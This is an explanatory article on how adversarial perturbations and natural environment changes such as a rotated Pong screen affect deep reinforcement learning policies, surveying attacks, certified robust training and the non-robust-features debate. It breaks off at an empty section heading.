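# How Environment Change and Adversarial Attack Alter What a Reinforcement Learning Policy Is Sensitive To

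## Policies, environment changes and adversarial perturbations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for good results. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. When the policy is a neural network that reads raw images, it can fail on an image that looks almost the same as one it handles well. The difference may be a small change that an attacker computed from the network itself, or an ordinary change in the surroundings, such as a brighter screen or a tilted camera, that nobody aimed at the network. A common way to harden policies is to train them against computed attacks, so it matters in practice whether both kinds of failure depend on the same features of the input.

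The Atari game Pong supplies a case where one kind of agent fails both ways. The agent moves the right-hand paddle, the computer moves the left one, and a side scores by getting the ball past the other's paddle. Final scores run from −21 to +21. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, took a well-trained Pong agent and interfered with what it saw. Under a perturbation computed from the agent's network, the average score over ten runs was −20.8. With the screen merely rotated by 3 degrees, it was −20.6. Korkmaz converts such losses into impact, the share of the score that a change removes:

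$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{min}}}$$

The attack has an impact of 0.995 and the rotation 0.99, which puts the undisturbed agent's score somewhere near 19.

Two nearly equal scores can have different causes. The lowest possible score in Pong is −21, so an agent that fails completely scores about the same whatever made it fail. Finding out whether the causes match requires examining which parts of the image the agent's decisions depend on.

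### Pong as a decision process

Formally, Pong is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Pong, the state comprises the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity, all stored in the emulator's memory. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation lists six actions, and the reward is a point won or lost.

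The agent receives an observation rather than the state itself, and in Pong the observation is a picture of the screen. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, and Korkmaz's agents use a later variant of it. Preprocessing in the 2013 paper turns the 210-by-160 colour screen into greyscale, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four frames, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is going. The network therefore reads 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Papers on attacks mostly write $s$ for this stack of frames and call it the state. This is harmless until someone tampers with the frames, which changes the observation but not the state of the game.

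From the frames the network estimates action values. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In this equation, the value of moving the paddle up now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move in the next state. Training repeatedly moves the network's outputs slightly towards the right-hand side, using transitions that the agent has stored from earlier play.

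The trained network has one output per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. This is called the greedy action, $a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. If the ball is heading for a spot above the paddle, the output for "up" should be larger than the output for "down". Because the choice depends only on which output is largest, a change to the image that raises all the outputs equally doesn't affect the action, but one that swaps the top two can send the paddle the wrong way.

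### From pixels to a sensitive direction

Training works because the network's outputs are differentiable functions of its weights. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back to every weight, and the algorithm uses the resulting derivatives to adjust the weights. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation can be carried one step further to find the derivative of an output with respect to each of the 28,224 pixel values. This list of derivatives is the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), a paper on image classifiers, interprets it as a local linear approximation. Close to a given image, the network behaves like a weighted sum of pixels, and the gradient gives each pixel's weight. Small changes to the pixels with the largest weights affect the output most.

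It takes some care to choose what to differentiate. The greedy action itself won't do, because a tiny nudge to a pixel almost never changes it, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, ran into this problem when they made the first attacks of this kind on trained policies. Their solution was to turn the action values into probabilities with a softmax,

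$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ (1 in their case) sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best action. The loss is then the cross-entropy, $J = -\log \pi(x, a^*(s))$: it grows as the altered frame $x$ makes the agent's original choice less probable. The agent goes on acting greedily, and the softmax serves only the attacker's calculation. Differentiating gives

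$$\nabla_x J = \frac{1}{T}\left( \sum_a \pi(x,a)\, \nabla_x Q(x,a) - \nabla_x Q(x, a^*(s)) \right).$$

The gradient therefore depends on how the action values change relative to one another, so an equal rise in all of them cancels out. It points towards images in which the weighted average of all the action values rises relative to the value of the original choice.

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connects this loss to the policy's decision. When $T$ is small, $J$ is approximately $1/T$ times the gap between the best action value in the altered frame and the value, in that same frame, of the action that was best before the change. The gradient counts as a sensitive direction because, among very small steps of equal length, a step along it raises the loss the most and so moves the policy away from its current decision fastest.

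An unconstrained gradient may not point in a visually meaningful direction, so *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) instead blurs one small patch of the screen at a time. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, gives the policy less precise information about where the ball is. The gradient has the advantage of covering every pixel at once, including combinations nobody would think to blur.

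### Computed perturbations

An adversarial perturbation exploits the input gradient. The cheapest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ is the set of network weights, and $y$ is the correct label. When the target is a policy, the greedy action replaces the label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker needs only one backward pass through the network to compute $\eta$, then adds it to the frame.

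Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small steps can change a network's output so much. Suppose the output were a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With Pong's 28,224 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.001$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the sum rises by about $28m$, though no pixel moves by more than a thousandth of its range. If the pixels move up or down at random instead, their effects mostly cancel. With weights of about equal size, the sum then typically changes by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or $0.17m$, which is 168 times less. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, since designers favour near-linear components that are easy to train. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*,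 Kos and Song (2017) found computed perturbations orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on Pong, which is consistent with this estimate.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm that measures it. Two are standard:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i|, \qquad \|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \eta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length. A fast gradient step with $\epsilon = 0.001$ on a Pong input has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.001 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.17. Turning only one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both norms. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the best step for a linear function keeps the gradient's proportions as well as its signs, so Huang and colleagues use $\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,\nabla_x J / \|\nabla_x J\|_2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. They also tried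 limiting the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to produce large changes to a few pixels. Against a Pong agent, this attack created a fake ball lower on the screen than the real one, and the paddle missed.

Huang and colleagues trained policies for four Atari games with three algorithms and found all of them vulnerable to adversarial attack. In many cases, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.001 cut the score by at least half. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so saving the frame in that format erases a perturbation this small. The attacker must therefore modify the network's input directly. This is a strong assumption about access, which a change such as tilting the camera does not require.

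*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) formulates an attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that achieves a given change in the output, whereas the fast gradient method fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for damage. For a policy, the attack looks for the frame closest to the original in which the greedy action is different. No closed formula gives that frame, so the search adds the distance from the original to a penalty for leaving the decision unchanged, and lowers the total over many small steps. This takes more computation than the fast gradient method, but it also gives a rough estimate of how far the current frame lies from the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the greedy action changes. The true distance could be shorter, since the search may miss a closer frame. This attack lowered the score of Korkmaz's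 Pong agent to −20.8.

A perturbation can change an agent's action without lowering its score. While the ball is moving away, for example, the paddle has time to recover from a wrong move. Kos and Song used the agent's estimate of its future reward to choose which frames to perturb. Perturbing about 120 chosen frames per episode did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which came to about 125 per episode. Counting changed actions and measuring lost score may therefore give different results for how sensitive a policy is.

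Carlini and Wagner also concede that no norm measures human perception perfectly, and the Pong case supports this. Rotating an 84-by-84 image by 3 degrees moves a point at the middle of the right edge, near the agent's paddle, by about two pixels. Where the paddle now covers former background, brightness changes by far more than 0.001, so the rotation is very large in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Korkmaz also measured the rotation and the Carlini-Wagner attack by perceptual distance, which uses a neural network's internal activations to estimate how different two images look to people. The rotation scored 0.10 and the attack 0.61. The rotation is therefore the smaller change by that measure, yet a guarantee that covers only small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations does not apply to it.

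### What can change in an environment

The rotated screen is an example of distributional shift, a difference between the distribution of interactions a policy trained on and the one it now meets. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define it through a single step of interaction. A shift occurs when the joint distribution of state, observation, action, next state and reward changes because something that generates them has changed. In Pong that could be any of the following:

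- The starting state: the ball enters play from a different spot.
- The observation: the game is the same, but the picture of it is tilted or brighter.
- The dynamics: the ball bounces at steeper angles, or the computer's paddle follows a better strategy.
- The reward: a lost point costs two instead of one.
- How actions are carried out: someone rounds the network's weights to run it on cheaper hardware, and it sometimes picks a different action.

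Both Pong failures come from changes to the observation, not to the true state of the game. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models attacks the same way, with the agent acting on an altered observation $\nu(s)$ while the game continues from the true state $s$. The failures differ formally in the source of the alteration. An attacker computes $\nu$ from one particular set of weights, whereas a rotation is the same for every agent. Huang and colleagues found, however, that perturbations computed for one agent often work, though less well, on another agent for the same game.

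However, Korkmaz used a different rotation angle in each game, from 1.4 degrees in BankHeist to 5 degrees in TimePilot, which suggests that Korkmaz chose the angles with some trial and error, even though without gradients.

A decision process is usually called stationary if its transition and reward probabilities stay the same over time, and non-stationary otherwise (*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) describes a non-stationary process as a series of stationary ones that share their states and actions, separated by changepoints at which the transition or reward probabilities change. A process with no changepoints is stationary. The game becomes non-stationary if the ball's speed doubles halfway through a match, but not merely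 because the ball moves, since it moves under the same rules in every frame. After the speed doubles, a policy that always makes the same move in the same position may no longer be the best one.

By this definition, tilting the screen for the whole run creates a shift between training and use, but the process is still stationary. The term "non-stationary" is often used more loosely. Korkmaz (2024) refers to non-stationary decision processes in connection with experiments that apply one image transformation throughout the run. Padakandla's definition covers only changes in transitions and rewards, so it excludes changes to the camera.

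### Fixed and learning policies

The claim that "the features change" when the environment does can mean two things, one of which concerns a fixed policy, whose weights no longer change after training. Such a policy may still respond to different features because its inputs are different. In a nonlinear network, the gradient of an action value varies from image to image, so the policy can have sensitivities on a tilted screen that it lacks on an upright one. By contrast, if each action value were a weighted sum of pixels, its gradient would be the same for every frame. Tilting the screen can also make the agent play worse and end up in positions it rarely met before, where its gradients may be different as well.

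The claim can also be about a policy that keeps learning. Its weights change, and it may come to use different features, for instance by tracking the ball through different pixels after enough practice on tilted screens. Learning also changes the data, even when the environment stays the same. Mnih and colleagues point out that if the best action switches from left to right, the training samples also shift from the left side to the right. Wibowo and colleagues don't count this change as distributional shift, because the rules that generate the data haven't changed.

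The central experiments, in Korkmaz's 2024 paper, use fixed policies. Korkmaz ran a trained Atari agent on ordinary frames, ran it again with every frame transformed, and compared the sensitive directions in the two runs. These experiments can't show whether an agent that kept learning in the changed environment would pick up different features. The same paper also compares agents from standard training with agents from adversarial training, which penalises a policy for changing its decision under small worst-case perturbations. These agents have different weights, but each is fixed when measured.

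Three views of the double failure in Pong differ on how tilting the screen should affect an adversarially trained agent. Zhang and colleagues motivate worst-case training with natural sensor errors, such as a wrong GPS reading. On that view, an agent that withstands the worst small perturbation should also withstand milder natural ones. A second view attributes both failures to non-robust features, which are patterns in the environment that help a policy during training but that a small change can destroy or reverse. Korkmaz treats sensitivity to natural change as a separate weakness that adversarial training does not remove and may worsen.

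## The view that training against worst-case perturbations also covers natural change

The argument for this view begins with a policy that makes the same decision for every image in a ball around an observation, meaning every image within some fixed distance of it. No disturbance that stays inside the ball changes that decision, whatever its source, because the policy responds only to the image. A noisy sensor could produce the same altered image as an attacker who has the network's weights.

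For a greedy policy, the condition is

$$\arg\max_a Q(\hat s, a) = a^*(s) \quad \text{for all } \hat s \in B(s),$$

where $B(s)$ is the ball around $s$. A proof that the condition holds for a given frame is called a certificate. Certificates for single frames can add up to a guarantee for a whole game. Altering the picture doesn't touch the game itself, so if the agent's first action stays the same, the game moves on exactly as it would have done, and the same reasoning applies to the next frame. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent for which they could certify every frame it met in testing, with a ball that allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. In those test games, no disturbance of that size could have cost the agent a point. A game with a different start might still reach a frame that fails the check.

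A weaker version of the argument applies to scores and needs no certificates. The worst perturbation in the ball gives the lowest expected score of any in the ball, so random noise of the same size can't reduce the expected score more.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues put this reasoning into a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one item to an ordinary decision process, the set $B(s)$ of observations that an adversary may show the agent in place of $s$. The adversary's choice depends only on the current state and follows the same rule throughout. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of a state under the worst such adversary satisfies

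$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s') \right].$$

The false observation $\hat s$ appears only in the policy, while the transition probabilities use the true state $s$. The minimum corresponds to the observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest expected return, taking later false observations into account.

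*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the model to natural sensor noise as well as attacks, so the "adversary" need not be a person. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still describes the method this way, crediting earlier training on attacked observations with robustness to observation noise too. For changes in physical parameters such as mass or length, however, the 2020 paper already recommended a different model, the robust Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities can vary.

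Zhang and colleagues also bound how much value a policy can lose to the worst adversary:

$$\max_s \left\{ V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s) \right\} \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\right).$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures the distance between two sets of action probabilities, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The bound's constant is $\alpha = 2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]$ times the largest reward in absolute value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward, but two policies can differ in value by at most 200 times that reward. For a greedy policy the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is informative only if no decision changes in any state. The bound is better used as a reason to penalise changed decisions in training than as an estimate of lost score.

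### Penalising a changed decision

For Q-learning, the penalty that Zhang and colleagues add to the ordinary training loss is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\left\{ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*(s)} \left[ Q_\theta(\hat s, a) - Q_\theta(\hat s, a^*(s)) \right],\ -c \right\}.$$

The bracket takes the value of an alternative action in the altered frame and subtracts the value, in that same frame, of the action the agent preferred in the clean frame. A positive difference means that the alternative now has the higher value. The maximum over $a$ selects the alternative with the highest value, and the maximum over $\hat s$ selects the frame in the ball where the difference is largest. The constant $c$ is a small safety margin. Once the original action leads by at least $c$ throughout the ball, the term stays at $-c$ and stops influencing the weights. The sum runs over a batch of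 states from earlier play.

Finding the worst frame in the ball is hard because a network's output has many local peaks. One option is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the ball. PGD may miss the worst frame and understate the danger. The other option, convex relaxation, replaces the network's nonlinear parts with looser constraints that are easy to optimise over. It can overstate the danger but never understates it, so it can yield certificates.

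PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 1/255 reduced a standard Pong agent's score from 21 to −21. Agents trained with either version of the penalty still scored 21. The convex version's certificates covered every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, while the PGD version had none in any game. Two agents can therefore look equally robust in testing when only one is proved to withstand every perturbation within the bound, whatever its cause. An older method, attacking half the frames during training, worked badly. Its Pong agent scored 10.1 undisturbed and −21 under attack.

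The penalty sometimes lowers the score when there is no attack. In Freeway, the convex version scored 30, against 34 for standard training. But on Humanoid, a simulated walking task, the corresponding penalty for continuous actions raised the score without an attack from about 5,270 to between 6,400 and 6,620.

### RADIAL and bounds on the action values

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, a method that needs less computation. It computes a lower bound $\underline Q$ and an upper bound $\overline Q$ on each action value over the whole ball, using interval bound propagation. This starts with the range each pixel can take, from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the upper end combines the highest value of each input that has a positive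 weight with the lowest value of each input that has a negative one. The lower end does the reverse. The resulting interval is usually wider than the true range, because the extremes of different units may never occur together in one image.

Training then minimises $\kappa \mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + (1-\kappa)\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, where $\kappa$ sets the balance and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\, \max\!\left(0,\ \overline Q(s,y,\epsilon) - \underline Q(s,a,\epsilon) + \eta \right) \right].$$

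$a$ is the action the agent took, and $y$ runs over the alternatives. $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is the amount by which $a$ beats $y$ in the clean frame (zero if it doesn't), and the margin $\eta$ is half of $Q_{\text{diff}}$. For example, if "up" is worth 2, "down" is worth 1, and the perturbation can move each by 0.4, then at worst "up" falls to 1.6 and "down" rises to 1.4. The decision is safe, but the lead of 0.2 is short of the 0.5 margin, and the loss is 0.3. If "down" were worth 1.9 instead, it could easily overtake "up", but the loss would be only 0.075 because confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm.

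Keeping most decisions unchanged under attack does not guarantee a good score. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this with a test that uses the bounds to list every action an attacker might be able to cause at each frame, then makes the agent take the one with the lowest estimated value. Zhang's RoadRunner agent had certificates for about 60% of its actions and scored 44,300 under an ordinary attack of size 1/255, but it scored 0 on this harsher test. The RADIAL agent scored 45,770 on the harsher test.

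Beyond the training radius, measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. Oikarinen and colleagues trained at 1/255 and reported a perfect score of 21 in Pong at 5/255, using ten attack steps per frame. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) reports a score of −17.7 at 5/255 with thirty steps.

### Whether a best robust policy exists

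An ordinary decision process has a single policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can fail once an adversary controls the observations. In their three-state example, one action earns a point in the first state and the other earns a point in the remaining two. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that takes the rewarded action for the state it sees earns 100 when undisturbed but 0 under attack, because the adversary always shows it a state that leads it to choose the wrong action. Choosing at random earns 50 from every starting state. Always taking the second action earns 100 from the last two states but 0 from the first, where the agent stays. No policy can match the random policy from the first state and still earn 100 from the other two, because any chance of taking the first action lets the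 adversary reduce the reward in those two states.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, answer that such cases are exceptional. They restrict the adversary to what they call the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state. If $b(s)$ is the action with the highest optimal value $Q^*$ in state $s$, this neighbourhood is

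$$B^*(s) = \left\{ \hat s \in B(s) : b(\hat s) = b(s) \right\}.$$

The perturbation may change how the state looks but not which action is best. Under this assumption, an optimal robust policy always exists, and it is the policy that is optimal without an attacker. A policy that is greedy with respect to $Q^*$ takes the right action whichever permitted observation it receives, so the adversary can't lower its score, and no policy under attack can beat the best score achievable without an attacker. If Li and colleagues are right, robustness need not reduce ordinary performance.

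Much depends on how often the assumption holds. Li and colleagues argue that the states where it fails occupy a volume of roughly $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, which would be vanishingly small for images. That estimate seems too optimistic. If the best action switches from "up" to "down" as the state varies smoothly, the two must be tied somewhere in between, and the ties typically form a surface. The states within $\epsilon$ of a surface fill a volume proportional to $\epsilon$, so they still become rare as perturbations shrink, but much more slowly than $\epsilon^d$ implies.

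The assumption also fits some natural errors badly. In a grid world from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the agent follows an exactly optimal policy with no neural network, yet an adversary that shifts its reported position by one cell can repeatedly drive it into a trap. A GPS error near a wall, the kind of error that originally motivated the framework, is a similar case because the best action at the reported position may differ from the best action at the true one.

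A tilted Pong screen fits much better, since tilting the picture doesn't change where the paddle should go. $Q^*$ is undefined for a picture that the game never produces, but one could give the tilted frame the value of the position it shows. Some policy would then be optimal on both upright and tilted screens, but this doesn't show that training on small pixel changes would find it.

Li and colleagues argue that standard training misses the robust policy, even if that policy is the same as the ordinary optimum, because of how training measures error. They construct a problem in which a learned $Q$ can be very close to $Q^*$ on average and choose well in nearly every state, while every state has a harmful perturbation nearby. This can happen because narrow spikes of error barely affect an average. If the largest error is small, only states near a real change in the best action remain vulnerable.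 Their training method therefore gives more weight to large errors, and in four Atari games its scores with and without a ten-step attack were nearly the same.

### Nature as the adversary

The same idea extends to environments that change over time. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that knows the current rules but not how they will evolve. They assume a speed limit on the change:

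$$W_1\!\left(p_t(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p_{t'}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right) \le L_p |t-t'|, \qquad |r_t(s,a,s') - r_{t'}(s,a,s')| \le L_r |t-t'|.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two distributions of next states is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The constants $L_p$ and $L_r$ limit how fast transitions and rewards can drift. Future transitions and rewards therefore lie in a ball around the current ones, and the ball grows as the agent looks further ahead.

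Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS), plans as if nature were an opponent choosing the environment's rules from this ball. It builds a tree of possible futures in which the agent's turns take the maximum over actions and nature's turns take the minimum over permitted rules. Nature's worst move has an explicit formula. It lowers the expected reward by $(L_p + L_r)|t-t_0|$, where $t_0$ is the present, and shifts as much probability as the limit allows to the worst next state. After each real step, the agent observes the new rules and plans again.

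Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS in a small grid with two goals, reached by bridges between holes. The right-hand goal is nearer, but one or both bridges become slippery over time. RATS always started towards the left, while a naive planner, which assumed the current rules would last, always went right. RATS did better than the naive planner when only the right bridge became slippery, and worse when only the left one did. It did have the best average over its worst 5% of runs, which is closer to what worst-case planning aims for.

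The computation RATS needs grows exponentially with its search depth. One factor is the number of states times the number of actions, raised to the power of the depth. With the experiment's 20 states, 4 actions and depth of 6, that factor alone is about 260 billion. The speed limit also rules out sudden changes unless $L_p$ is large. If the ball in Pong doubles its speed from one frame to the next, a planner that assumed slow drift has no guarantee.

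RATS protects against changes in the environment's rules, and the state-adversarial model protects against changes in the agent's observations. Their arguments have the same form, but a guarantee against one kind of change doesn't cover the other. Training policies against altered physics is a separate line of work.

### The size and shape of the ball

The argument's weak point is that natural changes to a picture may fall outside the ball. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 1/255 allows each pixel to change by one level. Making the whole screen 20 levels brighter changes every pixel by 20 times that amount. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can change a pixel next to a sharp black-and-white edge by all 255 levels. The certificate covers neither change. The policy may still handle both, and action values that are flat near a frame might well stay flat further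 out, but only testing could show this. Korkmaz's tests of such agents under natural change give reason for doubt.

Supporters can reply that the radius is adjustable. Wu and Vorobeychik raised it in stages, typically by 1/255 at a time, training several agents at some stages and continuing from the best. In Pong this gave near-perfect scores under attacks of up to 25/255, so the screen that is 20 levels brighter falls within the tested radius. This supports the view, although raising the radius without the repeated runs and selection gave a score of −21 at 20/255.

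Their results also show the drawbacks of a larger radius. Each training run took 4.5 million frames. Interval bounds become too loose to be useful at large radii, so the best Pong agents relied on simulated attacks, which provide no certificates. In RoadRunner, one version of the method scored 45,815 without perturbations but only 6,335 with perturbations of 15/255. Designers must also choose the radius beforehand. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for example, requires the radius, or an upper limit on it, during learning.

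No amount of training can make this kind of perturbation ball large enough to include the sideways shift. Suppose Pong's ball is 100 levels brighter than the background, and take two frames that differ only in whether it is high or low on the screen. Halfway between them is an image with two faint balls, which differs from each frame by at most 50 levels at any pixel. If the policy keeps its decision within 50 levels of both frames, it must make the same decision in both, so it can't follow the ball. Moving the ball by a single pixel changes the pixels at its edge by the full 100 levels, so a radius that includes the shift forces the policy to ignore the ball's position.

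The better reply is to change the shape of the set. It could contain the original frame tilted by any angle up to 3 degrees, or brightened by any amount up to 20 levels, instead of every image within some distance. This set would leave out the image with two faint balls. Oikarinen and colleagues say that RADIAL extends easily to rotations and changes of colour or brightness, using existing methods for checking image classifiers, but leave this to future work. They also state that their method doesn't address robustness to changing environment conditions.

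Changing the shape means the designer has to list the changes to be covered, and their combinations, before training. A guarantee for tilts doesn't cover brightness, and separate guarantees for tilts and brightness don't cover a screen that is both tilted and brighter. The original argument was attractive because it seemed to make such a list unnecessary.

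## The view that both weaknesses come from fragile features of the environment

On this second view, adversarial attacks and changes in camera tilt or brightness all do their damage through the same few patterns in the image, called non-robust features. An attacker reverses these patterns on purpose and a tilted camera breaks them by accident, so a policy that stopped using them would resist both, without anyone having to list every tilt and brightness in advance.

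The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation:

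$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose ear shape has an average agreement of 0.6 with the label "cat" or "dog", and a faint texture has an average agreement of 0.8. If an attacker can lower the agreement by 0.1 for ear shape and 1.5 for the texture, the averages fall to 0.5 and −0.7, so the texture now points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only agreement with the label on unaltered images, so in this example it would favour the texture.

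### Learning from mislabelled images

The main evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard classifier put it in a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog might get a tiny perturbation towards "frog" and the label "frog", although people still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. When they picked the new classes at random, it classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

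In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then call dogs frogs and score close to zero, but the actual accuracy was 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help classify ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

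Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the result depends on how the perturbations are found. Nakkiran's attack fools one network but leaves ten others trained on the same data correct. Its perturbations fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack of the same size. A new classifier trained on them, as in the harder version, reached 2.5% accuracy on correctly labelled photographs, so it learned almost nothing useful from them. The perturbations seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

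Nakkiran also built a dataset of nearly all-black and all-white images, with no obvious fragile pattern and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds even under perturbations of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a deep network trained until it also fitted the wrong labels could be fooled on almost every test image by a perturbation of 0.01, because it had overfitted.

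Nakkiran also argues that the definition is too loose. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the data and differs only on inputs outside the data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, which makes it hard to say that they belong to the data rather than to the network that learned them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that fixing a network's quirks won't remove the vulnerability while useful fragile features remain, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict this. They add that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. Some architectures may learn fragile features that others don't.

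### The theory in 2025 and 2026

Crawford and colleagues call the theory widely accepted but incomplete, and they estimate how often attacks instead exploit quirks of a single network. They train four more networks of the same design and measure how much each perturbation changes those networks' outputs. If the change is less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, the attack probably exploited a quirk of its target. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks met this criterion when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Many attacks on Atari policies use 1/255 or less, so if policies behave like these classifiers, a good share of such attacks may have little to do with features of the game.

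Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. They propose a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This is mostly harmless on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change many features slightly at once so that the small effects add up. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a full-sized image classifier, their evidence is indirect and supports only the claim that robust training reduces superposition.

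Superposition could also explain the mislabelled images, since the perturbations would be combinations of features that are useful on their own. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two theories by arguing that adversarial training removes non-robust features because they raise the loss under attack, which leaves less overlap. The theories still have different implications for Pong. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial failure, tilting the screen may harm the policy in a different way, because a tilt wouldn't line up all the small overlaps as an attacker does.

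### From labels to rewards

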